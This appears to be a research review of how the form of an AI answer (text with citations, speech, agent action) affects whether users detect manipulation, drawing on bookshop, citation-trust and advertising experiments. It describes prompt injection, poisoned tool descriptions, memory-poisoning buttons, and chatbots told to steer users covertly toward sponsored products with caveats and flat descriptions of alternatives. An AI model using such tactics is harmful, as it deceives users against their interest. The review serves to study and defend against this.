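# How the Form of an AI Answer Affects Whether People Notice Manipulation

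## What counts as detecting a manipulated answer

In this report, a *manipulated answer* is AI output that someone has deliberately steered against the user's interest. Anyone who controls an AI assistant's instructions, or the material it reads, can do this. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and human-computer interaction have tested whether users notice when AI output is wrong or slanted, how often they check it, and what checking achieves. Their experiments are hard to compare because the output takes quite different forms, and "detecting" a problem has meant anything from vague unease to an exact account of what went wrong.

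### One recommendation in three forms

Suppose someone has secretly made a travel assistant favor one hotel in Lisbon, and a user asks it for a place to stay. The assistant might recommend the hotel in a paragraph with links to a review site and a city guide. It might recommend the hotel aloud through a speaker, without mentioning a source. If the user has also asked it to make the booking, it might book a room and report that the trip is arranged. In that case, the assistant is acting as an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a payment card.

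| Answer form | How it reaches the user | Source on display | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with citations | By eye | Yes | A statement to accept or reject |
| Speech | By ear | No | A statement to accept or reject |
| Agent's action | By eye, often afterwards, in a confirmation or log | Often none for the choice itself | A completed act to leave alone or undo |

The forms differ in several ways at once. Readers can reread a sentence, but listeners have to remember it. A link lets the user check a source. A recommendation leaves the decision open, while a booking may cost money to reverse. If users detected manipulation more often in text than in speech, the comparison alone could not show whether reading or the links made the difference. To separate these features, an experiment needs versions that change one and hold the rest constant, such as an assistant that reads its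 sources aloud, one that prints text without links, or one that shows its shortlist before paying.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on source links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant, whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. The researchers randomly assigned which questions got links, so a difference between linked and unlinked answers comes from the links.

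In a second case, a shopping experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". One group used a search page that moved sponsored titles up the results. Another used a chat assistant that listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. A further group used the same chat, but with the model instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored titles. The neutral chat separates the effect of the interface from the effect of the persuasion, which comparing only the search page with the persuasive chat would not have done. Nearly all of the change in what people chose came from the persuasion.

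No study cleanly compares text, speech and action together. Experimenters have mostly tested one form at a time, with different tasks and different people, so a difference between two studies' results could have many causes besides the form of the answer.

### Manipulation and honest error

Much of the evidence on how people check AI output, including the experiment by Kim and colleagues, concerns errors that nobody set out to profit from, such as an assistant giving the wrong distance from a hotel to the station. This evidence applies only partly to manipulation.

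One reason is that participants in that experiment relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and a manipulator can remove such contradictions. Salvi and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the model to hide its persuasive intent, which roughly halved the detection score in their study. Manipulation can also leave clues that an error would not, such as hard selling. The persuasive chat was easier to spot than the neutral one, which only put sponsored titles first.

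A manipulated answer can be true in every sentence. For example, an assistant might recommend a Lisbon hotel and give its correct rating and price, but leave out three better hotels. A user who opened every link would find each claim confirmed, and would have to search for alternatives to notice the omission. Researchers therefore can't use the share of false statements people catch to estimate the share of manipulated answers they would catch.

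"Against the user's interest" is hard to apply to a single case, because the hotel an AI steers a user toward might suit that user well. Salvi and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship didn't depend on a book's quality or on what the reader wanted. Their experiment measures steering for someone else's benefit, but not how much any one reader lost.

Manipulation usually gets in by one of three routes:

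- **The operator's instructions.** The company that runs an assistant gives it standing orders that users do not see. The persuasive bookshop worked this way.
- **Planted source material.** Someone puts false or slanted material where the system will look things up. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, an experiment on compromised agents with 303 participants, included a programming assistant whose poisoned reference material led it to suggest a malicious software package.
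- **Hidden instructions in content the system reads.** A web page, email or document contains text that the system treats as a command. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*, and the US standards institute NIST lists it among attacks on generative AI in a taxonomy that the OECD summarises in its AI Policy Navigator.

Li and colleagues also built a travel agent similar to the Lisbon example. They altered the description of one of its tools so that the agent inflated a competitor's price, then reasoned correctly from that price to the favoured vendor. Companies also use hidden instructions commercially. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that carry an instruction for the assistant's memory, for example to treat the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31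 companies in 14 industries. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may give a slanted recommendation in a later conversation that has no visible connection with the button.

How an answer was manipulated affects what a reader can learn by checking it. Opening a cited page helps little if the page itself was planted. If a page contains hidden instructions, its visible text may look ordinary. An operator's instructions to the AI don't appear on any page.

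### Trust, reliance, suspicion, verification and identification

*Trust* is a user's belief that a system or its answer is dependable. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much later work uses, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a rating scale. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the output or adopting it as one's own answer. It becomes *overreliance* when the output is wrong or manipulated.

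Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. A traveller may trust the assistant but still phone the hotel because that is quicker, or distrust it but accept the booking anyway at the end of a long day. Lee and See named time pressure, workload and the effort of using a system among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, cite an older experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

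Scharowski and colleagues also show how the word "trust" misleads. In two experiments on whether explanations raise trust in an algorithm, one team counted how often people followed its predictions and reported that trust rose. The other team used a questionnaire and found no change. These results need not conflict, because the teams used the same word for different measurements. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, likewise concludes that researchers cannot tell from trust measures whether people rely on AI at the right moments.

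Reliance is also hard to measure. Kim and colleagues recorded whether a participant's final answer agreed with the assistant's. This common method counts people as relying on the recommendation even if they would have picked the Lisbon hotel anyway. Many researchers avoid this problem by asking for an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. If the answers are numbers, they can then compute the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice that a person moves. A traveller who guesses that a fair room price is 100 euros, is told 140 by the assistant and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way. Neither measure shows whether a person noticed anything odd about the advice.

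*Suspicion* comes closer to noticing. In the broad sense used here, it is a feeling that something is wrong without knowing what. *The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines it more narrowly as a combination of uncertainty, extra thinking (such as looking for other explanations) and a perception of ill intent. By that definition, a user who thinks "the machine has slipped up again" is not suspicious. This matters for manipulation because a user who mistakes a steered answer for a clumsy error may correct one detail and accept the rest. The paper also distinguishes suspicion from low trust, although distrust can trigger suspicion and trust tends to inhibit it.

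Researchers generally measure suspicion by asking participants about it afterwards. Li and colleagues asked whether participants had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. Even a neutral question like this gives people a reason to look back and find something, and *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes several problems with the method. Studies also treat unsure replies differently. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, excluded "Not sure" from its detection measure.

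*Identification* means correctly saying what someone manipulated. Li and colleagues scored it from written descriptions of the attack. In the study's basic condition, 8.6% of participants noticed something, but only 2.7% identified the attack, so a reported detection rate can depend on which measure a writer chooses. Salvi and colleagues combine noticing and identification in one score. They asked participants whether the assistant had favoured any products, then which ones. The score is the share of the named products that were actually sponsored, or zero for participants who had seen no bias.

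*Verification* means comparing the output with evidence outside it, such as a cited page or the actual state of a shopping cart. Rereading the answer or asking the same assistant whether it is sure does not count. Kim and colleagues logged clicks on source links, which show that a person opened a source but not what they read. In a smaller study before their main experiment, some participants checked the sources and still agreed with a wrong answer.

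Results do not transfer from one measure to another, because the same user can look careful on one and careless on another. Someone might rate their trust in the travel assistant six out of seven, verify its answer by opening the link to the review site, and still take the hotel it steered them toward. A study that recorded only the click would classify this person as careful, even though they neither suspected nor identified the manipulation and over-relied on the assistant.

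### From a clue to a changed decision

To avoid being misled by a manipulated answer, a user must have a clue available, check the answer, find the problem, and act on it. These steps are meant for sorting evidence, not as an established psychological model. Users don't always follow them in order. Some check out of habit before noticing a clue, and others become suspicious only while checking.

A hypothetical example shows why the sorting is useful. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 manipulated answers leave a clue the user could find. The user looks in 30% of those cases, or 240. The user finds the problem in half of those, or 120, and acts on 90% of them, so the manipulation fails 108 times. If a perfect checking tool made every look succeed, a study of the tool alone would report 100% success. The manipulation would still work 784 times, because the user usually doesn't look.

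The clues to manipulation depend on the form of the answer. A written answer about the hotel may link to a page that does not support it. A spoken answer may contain nothing to inspect, so the user has to rely on their own knowledge or a separate search. If an agent books the hotel, the evidence may be in a confirmation email or in the *action log*, the record of steps that some agents show. Whether the user looks for these clues depends partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself.

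Most studies cover one or two of the steps. Link clicks measure the looking step. The bookshop experiment scored both whether people noticed bias and whether they could name the promoted books. With the openly persuasive chat, 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did named the promoted books with about 80% accuracy, so most of the failure was in noticing. The experiment also covered the last step. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could again choose between their book and a dollar. Most of those who had kept the book kept it again, for whatever reason, even though they now knew about the steering. A user may also act without understanding, by booking elsewhere because something feels wrong, which protects them as well as identifying the manipulation would.

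### Hits, false alarms and the user who flags everything

A person who flagged every answer as manipulated would catch all the manipulated ones. Any measure of detection therefore needs two figures: the *hit rate* H, the share of manipulated answers a person flags, and the *false-alarm rate* F, the share of clean answers the person flags.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone, combines them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. In the present case, each answer strikes the user as more or less odd. Manipulated answers seem odder on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the user flags whatever passes a personal threshold. The hit rate thus depends both on how far apart the ranges lie (*sensitivity*) and on where the user has set the threshold (*response bias*).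 Two formulas separate these:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. d' (read "d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in standard deviations. A d' of 0 means the user cannot tell manipulated answers from clean ones. c is positive when the user is reluctant to flag answers and negative when the user flags them readily.

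Consider two invented users:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 40% | 10% | −0.25 | −1.28 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Second user | 60% | 25% | 0.25 | −0.67 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The second user catches 50% more manipulated answers than the first, but also raises two and a half times as many false alarms, because they have a lower threshold for calling an answer manipulated. If anything, they are slightly worse at telling manipulated answers from unmanipulated ones.

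The distinction matters in practice. Quality-control inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in response bias, so the remedies in use would fail if the inspectors had lost their ability to see faults. Training in spotting AI output might likewise only teach people to answer "AI" more often. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) examines training that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could easily have produced such a habit. Yet sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36, while the small shift in response bias (c) was not statistically significant.

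Studies of manipulated answers can seldom distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion, because few include the clean answers needed to measure false alarms. Li and colleagues gave each participant three scenarios, all containing an attack. All five versions of the bookshop promoted sponsored titles in some way. If a warning raises the share of people who notice something in designs like these, either better judgement or greater suspicion could be the reason.

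The value d' is free of response bias only if both ranges follow a bell curve with equal spread, which researchers cannot test with simple yes-or-no responses. Small numbers are also a problem because a rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one trial before dividing. A person who saw a single manipulated answer and caught it then gets a hit rate of 1.5 out of 2, or 75%, and one who missed it gets 25%. Both figures are largely a result of the correction, so individual estimates require each person to judge many answers.

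The rarity of manipulated answers affects the share of flags that are right more than any of this does. Suppose someone has manipulated 1 answer in 100, and the first user reads 10,000 answers. The user flags 40 of the 100 manipulated answers and 10% of the 9,900 clean ones, or 990. Of those 1,030 flags, 40 are right, or about 4%. For the second user, the share is a little over 2%. In an experiment where half the answers were manipulated, 80% of the first user's flags would be right, with the same ability to spot manipulation and the same threshold. Laboratory tasks are often closer to that even split. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, half of the assistant's answers were wrong by design.

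Where a sensible user should set the threshold depends on this rarity and on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for people checking AI-assisted work. Put in terms of manipulation, a person should flag an answer only if what they see is at least β* times as likely to come from a manipulated answer as from a clean one, where

β* = (share clean ÷ share manipulated) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

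If 1 answer in 100 is manipulated and the stakes are equal for manipulated and clean answers, β* is 99. A user with the first user's sensitivity who followed the rule would flag almost nothing and catch about 4 in every 100,000 manipulated answers. The first user's threshold, where the ratio is about 2.2, makes sense only if the stakes in a manipulated answer are about 45 times those in a clean one. That may well be true for a medical question or a large payment, but it probably isn't for a hotel room in Lisbon, so a traveller who never checks may be acting reasonably and still be easy to manipulate.

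## What people notice from the wording of an answer

A traveller who opens no links can judge an answer only by its wording. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues is a good measure of how much manipulation people can notice from wording alone, because the researchers asked participants not to look the books up on the web.

### Five versions of a bookshop

The researchers ran two experiments, in January and February 2026, and preregistered both, filing their predictions and methods of analysis before collecting data. The first had 1,209 participants and compared the search page with the neutral and persuasive chats. The second added 803 people and two variants of the persuasive chat. In the labelled variant, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each one "Sponsored". In the concealed variant, they told the model to persuade people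 without letting them notice.

Each chat user got one of five models at random, all among the strongest available at the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. For each request, the chat displayed the five closest matches in the catalogue, one of which was sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

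| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Named books that were sponsored (people who reported bias) | Detection score (everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

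The search page left the rate close to 20%, while the persuasive chat roughly tripled it. The five models did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

Warning people and labelling the books lowered the share who chose a sponsored one by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The experiment had about 400 people per version, too few to measure this difference precisely. The plausible range runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may have helped somewhat. The labels did little to change how the models argued, except that a model sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

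### Why the detection scores are so low

Everyone who reported no bias gets a detection score of zero, so the average for a version is roughly the share of people who reported bias multiplied by how accurately they named the books. For the persuasive chat, 22.3% times 80.1% gives the 17.9% in the table. Few people reported bias in that chat, but those who did usually named the books correctly. The average alone doesn't show this, because it could be the same if everyone had sensed bias but hardly anyone could say where it was.

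On the search page, where the wording gave no clue, 11.7% of people said they had noticed bias, but they named sponsored books at close to the rate expected from guessing. Many of them were probably complaining about something else, such as a narrow choice of genres. So about one person in nine reports bias even without any persuasion, and the persuasive chat raised that share by only about 12 points. If the neutral chat is treated as unbiased, even though it listed sponsored books first, d' is about 0.5. For the concealed version, the share reporting bias was not statistically different from the neutral chat's. Some of the people who reported bias in the concealed version had still noticed the steering, because they named the right books 68% of the time.

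The wording of the question also matters. Participants answered yes or no to "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations. A shopper who found the assistant pushy might not have called that bias. In the labelled version, 60% answered no, even though the researchers had told them about the promotion and marked the books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt that openly declared promotion isn't bias. The 22.3% figure could underestimate how many people felt pushed by the persuasive chat.

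People's memory of what they saw is not very reliable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent, 29.5% of the control group remembered a label identifying the chatbot as AI, although they had not been shown one.

Earlier evidence on advertising suggests that readers can notice a product without recognising that someone is promoting it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot that worked personalised advertising into some of its answers. Participants generally noticed the product mentions but did not necessarily think of them as ads. Even when the chatbot disclosed the advertising, 49% noticed no ads. People rated the answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than the answers without ads, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive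 when it disclosed the advertising. By these measures of trust, the hidden advertising did not make people warier.

Advertising in chatbots is now common. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google put ads into its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An ad in a separate, marked box is easier to tell apart from the advice than a recommendation whose wording favours the sponsor, the kind the bookshop experiment tested.

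### What the persuasion looked like

The persuasive chat promoted sponsored books in ways a reader could have seen by comparing the descriptions on the screen. Salvi and colleagues had three language models classify the tactics in every book description, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Claims that a book suited this particular reader appeared 65 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims in their favour were rare, appearing 3 points more often.

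People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model had attached caveats and warnings to the alternatives, or had described them in a flat, perfunctory way. Praise for the sponsored book was a weaker predictor, but it could hardly have been a strong one, since nearly every sponsored book received it. Because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation, this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the caveats influenced people's choices. Still, the finding suggests one reason why so few people noticed the manipulation. Readers tend to be on guard against a gushing recommendation, but a lukewarm description of an unfamiliar book looks like information, and they would have to know the book to see that the description is unfair.

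When told to hide its intent, the model toned down the tactics a reader could most easily spot. The gap in length shrank from 67 words to 29, and the difference in how flatly it described the alternatives almost disappeared. The gap in caveats shrank less, from 55 points to 38.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Compared with the neutral chat, the openly persuasive version raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 34 points and the share reporting bias by about 12. The concealed version raised them by about 14 and 4. Concealing the steering this way therefore removed more than half of its effect on choices and about two thirds of the additional reports of bias. A company that fears exposure may accept that trade, but the open version works better for one that only wants to sell books, since most people didn't notice the steering in that version either.

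### Factual errors and one-sided answers

Whether readers notice a fault in an answer also depends on the kind of fault. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds in two crowdsourced experiments. Each worker read ten questions with a short answer to each and rated the quality of the answers on four-point scales, without having to point out what was wrong. The researchers had planted the faults, and nobody stood to gain from them.

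The first experiment, with 96 workers, was about factual errors. One question was where to combine hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina, and the false one was Penedès in Spain, where growers do not produce Malbec. Only some answers came with a source link. The second experiment, with 27 workers, was about one-sidedness. A question about how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy had three answers. One covered both the damage and Nixon's later rehabilitation, another focused on the damage and mentioned achievements in passing, and the third covered only the damage.

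Workers could tell the one-sided answers from the balanced ones. The planted one-sidedness had a medium-sized effect on their ratings of viewpoint diversity and a small effect on their ratings of balance. Planted errors made much less difference, but the paper contradicts itself about their effect. The text reports no statistically significant effect on any rating, while the results table lists p = 0.014 for the errors' effect on how factually correct the answers seemed, below the researchers' threshold of 0.05. The table gives no effect size for this entry.

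The two statements can be roughly reconciled. With 960 ratings, a p-value of 0.014 means that the planted errors accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in the ratings, less than the 1% the researchers require to call an effect small. The sentence in the text is therefore wrong, but the conclusion behind it, that workers mostly missed the errors, still holds. The result could also be a fluke, since it is one of nine tests in that part of the table.

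Errors affected the ratings more on some questions than on others, so workers probably caught some errors and missed others. The effect did not measurably depend on how well workers said they knew the topic. Those who felt familiar with a subject rated the answers differently overall, but they were no better at separating true answers from false ones.

One-sidedness was easier to notice because anyone who knows that people disagree about Nixon can see from the text that the answer leaves out one side. The researchers also picked broad or contested questions for this experiment, so readers had reason to expect several views. But a reader needs a fact about Spanish wine to reject the Malbec answer, which doesn't supply that fact, and the false version reads as smoothly as the true one. Workers in the first experiment described themselves as rather unfamiliar with most of the topics.

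The two experiments used different questions and different people, so how much easier bias was to detect than factual errors is uncertain. *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (Łajewska, 2024), an earlier summary of the experiments, reports only that readers detect bias more easily than factual errors, and the evidence supports little more than that. The researchers also warn that they used isolated, easily detectable errors, and that real ones are likely to be much harder to identify.

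Noticing one-sidedness could help people detect manipulation, which often works by leaving things out. But most people did not notice that the persuasive bookshop was heavily one-sided. One likely reason for the difference is that Łajewska and colleagues asked about balance after every answer, which prompts people to look for it, while Salvi and colleagues asked about bias only once, after the shopping. The other likely reason is that readers usually have some idea of what a fair account of Watergate would include, but not of what a fair account of four unfamiliar novels would include.

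People notice manipulation much more often when they can compare the answer with a fair version. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people compared manipulative answers with neutral ones in 11 scenarios. They recognised the manipulation in 82.9% of the 374 comparisons. The rate was 91% when the assistant favoured a brand, but only 50% when it used excessive flattery. The participants were being interviewed about manipulative design, so they were more alert than ordinary users, who also see only one answer.

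Users can ask for a layout that treats the options alike. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a prompt of about thirty tokens (a few short phrases) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The experiment tested the models' answers, not people's judgement, but the remedy is attractive because users don't have to suspect anything to use it.

### Noticing and resisting

People who notice that an assistant is steering them may still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain chat with a shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels. The GPT-4 assistant had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with others, without lying. Participants then made a hypothetical purchase, rated both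 books, and said whether they thought the assistant had tried to influence them.

About 61% of participants said the assistant had promoted one of the novels, and 96% of those named the right one. The steering still worked. The researchers estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had promoted that one, so about 68% took the promoted book, compared with the 50% expected without any influence. The effect remained clear among people who had recognised the steering. It was somewhat stronger among those who had not, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.09).

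The 61% is much higher than the 22.3% in the later bookshop, but noticing would have been easier in the earlier task. Werner and colleagues told participants beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Participants compared only two books, and they earned two pounds if they answered the questions about steering correctly. Because the assistant steered everyone, the experiment can't show how often people would suspect steering when there was none, and someone who always suspects a salesman could have appeared to notice it. Guessing can't explain much of the result, though, because guessers would have named the wrong book half the time.

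A more serious weakness is that people answered the question about influence after they had made their choice. Some may have worked out what the assistant was doing only when the question made them think back, too late to resist. The experiment therefore does not show how people choose when they already know the assistant is steering them.

In the labelled bookshop study, the researchers announced the promotion before anyone chose, and 55.5% still took a sponsored book. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. Knowing about an attempt to persuade can evidently help people resist it, but not reliably. People can also resist manipulation without noticing it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) found that warnings made people follow steered advice less often but didn't make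 them flag more of it.

One explanation for the gap is that knowing about a bias does not tell a person how to correct for it. A traveller who realises that the assistant favours one Lisbon hotel still has only the assistant's descriptions to judge by, and must guess how far to discount them. Another explanation is that the promoted option may be appealing. The assistant in the Murakami experiment had instructions to tell the truth, so its reasons for recommending a novel could have been good, and a person who recognised the steering and bought the book anyway did not necessarily make a mistake.

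### Whether satisfied customers are harmed

One objection is that steering may do people no harm if they are content with what the assistant steered them toward. The bookshop experiment offers some support, because participants chose between their book and a dollar both before and after the researchers revealed the sponsorship and the experiment's purpose.

| Version | Kept the book before the reveal | Kept the book after it | Switched from book to dollar | Switched from dollar to book |
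|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 people | 1 person |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 people | 5 people |
| Persuasive chat, labelled | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 people | 3 people |
| Persuasive chat, concealed | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 people | 3 people |

Before the reveal, people who had used a persuasive chat were at least as willing to keep their book as people who had used the search page, and about as confident that it suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had convinced people rather than merely getting them to go along.

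This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it looks. All five books on offer closely matched the person's request, and the sponsored one was chosen from them at random, so even a reader who was completely fooled would usually have ended up with a reasonable book. The test also compared the book with a dollar, when the relevant comparison is with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. If the assistant dismissed a novel in half a sentence, the person wouldn't know enough about it to regret missing it. In every version, more than 60% took the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so most participants were not very attached to their choice to begin with.

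The second offer is more informative because everyone knew about the steering by then. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book from the persuasive chat, 26 (about one in six) gave it up, compared with 10 of the roughly 133 who had kept one from the search page. The books had not changed, so the 26 who gave up theirs after the chat had been content only while they didn't know how the assistant had persuaded them to choose it.

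The sixth of people who gave up their book may have concluded that the assistant had oversold it, or they may have resented the manipulation and given up a book they would have enjoyed. Salvi and colleagues think resentment is more likely. Neither reading fits the labelled version well, because it showed almost the same drop even though people there had known about the promotion from the start. The researchers suggest that these people learned more from the full explanation than from the labels. The other five sixths kept their book, and the objection holds for them as far as this test can show.

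Many people object to hidden promotion whether or not they end up with a worse product. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. A common worry was that hidden ads would bias their choices without their noticing. The survey is small and exploratory, and people often tolerate advertising they say they dislike.

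Steering can also cost the user money. *Just Ask for a Table* describes earlier tests in which most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. A passenger might be happy with that flight and still have overpaid. The bookshop experiment could not detect this kind of loss, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and on average cost no more than the rest.

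## How citations raise trust before anyone opens them

A citation lets readers check a claim against its source, but it can also make the claim seem better supported to readers who never open the source. If the Lisbon assistant puts a small numbered link to a city guide after the hotel's name, the traveller may trust the recommendation more without knowing whether the guide mentions the hotel.

A manipulator could exploit this. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

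1. Citations raise trust in an answer.
2. They do so whether or not the cited source supports the claim.
3. Few people check.
4. A manipulated answer therefore gains from having citations.

### Relevant and random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the first two premises. In March 2024, 303 people each typed about ten of their own questions into a website that passed them to ChatGPT. The site cut each answer to at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. The citations were pages that a Google search found for the finished answer. For some participants, the site replaced them with pages found for other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon could cite a page on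 an unrelated topic.

Answers without citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, or a sixth of a standard deviation, and adding four more made no significant difference.

Ding and colleagues state in their summary that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this less firmly. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Trust was therefore only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. They did not test this difference directly, and with so few ratings it could easily be due to chance.

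The loss of 0.27 points is puzzling. Participants saw only numerals unless they moved the mouse over one to reveal the web address, which they did for about one answer in ten. In the other nine, random and relevant citations looked identical. Trust in the answers people checked would have had to fall by almost 3 points to lower the average by 0.27, but the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. The researchers also did not find that trust in later answers fell after someone had checked a random citation.

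Much of the loss may therefore be due to chance differences between the groups. The analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although ratings from the same person tend to be similar. If those ratings correlated at 0.3, for example, the margins of error would be nearly twice as wide. Having citations would still have a statistically significant effect, but making them random would not.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that an unopened citation raises trust. An unopened random citation should raise it as much as a relevant one, because participants couldn't tell them apart without hovering. The experiment doesn't show that people still trust an answer after seeing that its source doesn't match. Many commercial assistants display the name of the cited site, which would expose some mismatches at a glance.

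### Why checking goes with lower trust

People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues expected this based on the idea that trust is "anti-monitoring", which they take from the philosopher Annette Baier's work. For example, someone who trusts a mechanic leaves the garage while the mechanic works on the car. On this view, distrust leads people to check.

Checking a citation could also lower trust. A reader might hover over a numeral out of curiosity, see an irrelevant web address and give the answer a lower rating. Or a strange answer might cause both the checking and the low rating. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because participants chose whether to check and rated each answer only once. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to choose at random who checks. Asking for a rating before and after a check would also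 show whether the people who check were already distrustful.

Ding and colleagues also compared answers whose random citations people had checked with answers that had no citations. Average trust was 7.55 for the first group and 7.73 for the second, which was not a significant difference. Looking at the address could remove the trust that a bad citation adds, but it could just as well be that the people who checked were more sceptical to begin with.

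### A larger experiment on AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how citations affect trust among 4,927 American adults. All participants read the same answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The researchers randomly varied only how the answers were presented. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer seemed on a seven-point scale, and the trust score is the average of these five ratings. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

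| Presentation, compared with a plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With uncertain statements highlighted in colour | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| With the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The links raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, about half the effect in the smaller experiment. The researchers reshuffled the group assignments many times to see how often chance alone would produce differences this large, and got p-values of 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming even with this many people. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree. The effect was statistically significant for only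 three of the nine questions.

Li and Aral also tested invalid links on seven of the questions. In a random selection of each person's answers, they replaced one link with one that was broken (on five questions) or led to an irrelevant page (on two). Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that references create a "veneer of rigor" whether or not they are valid.

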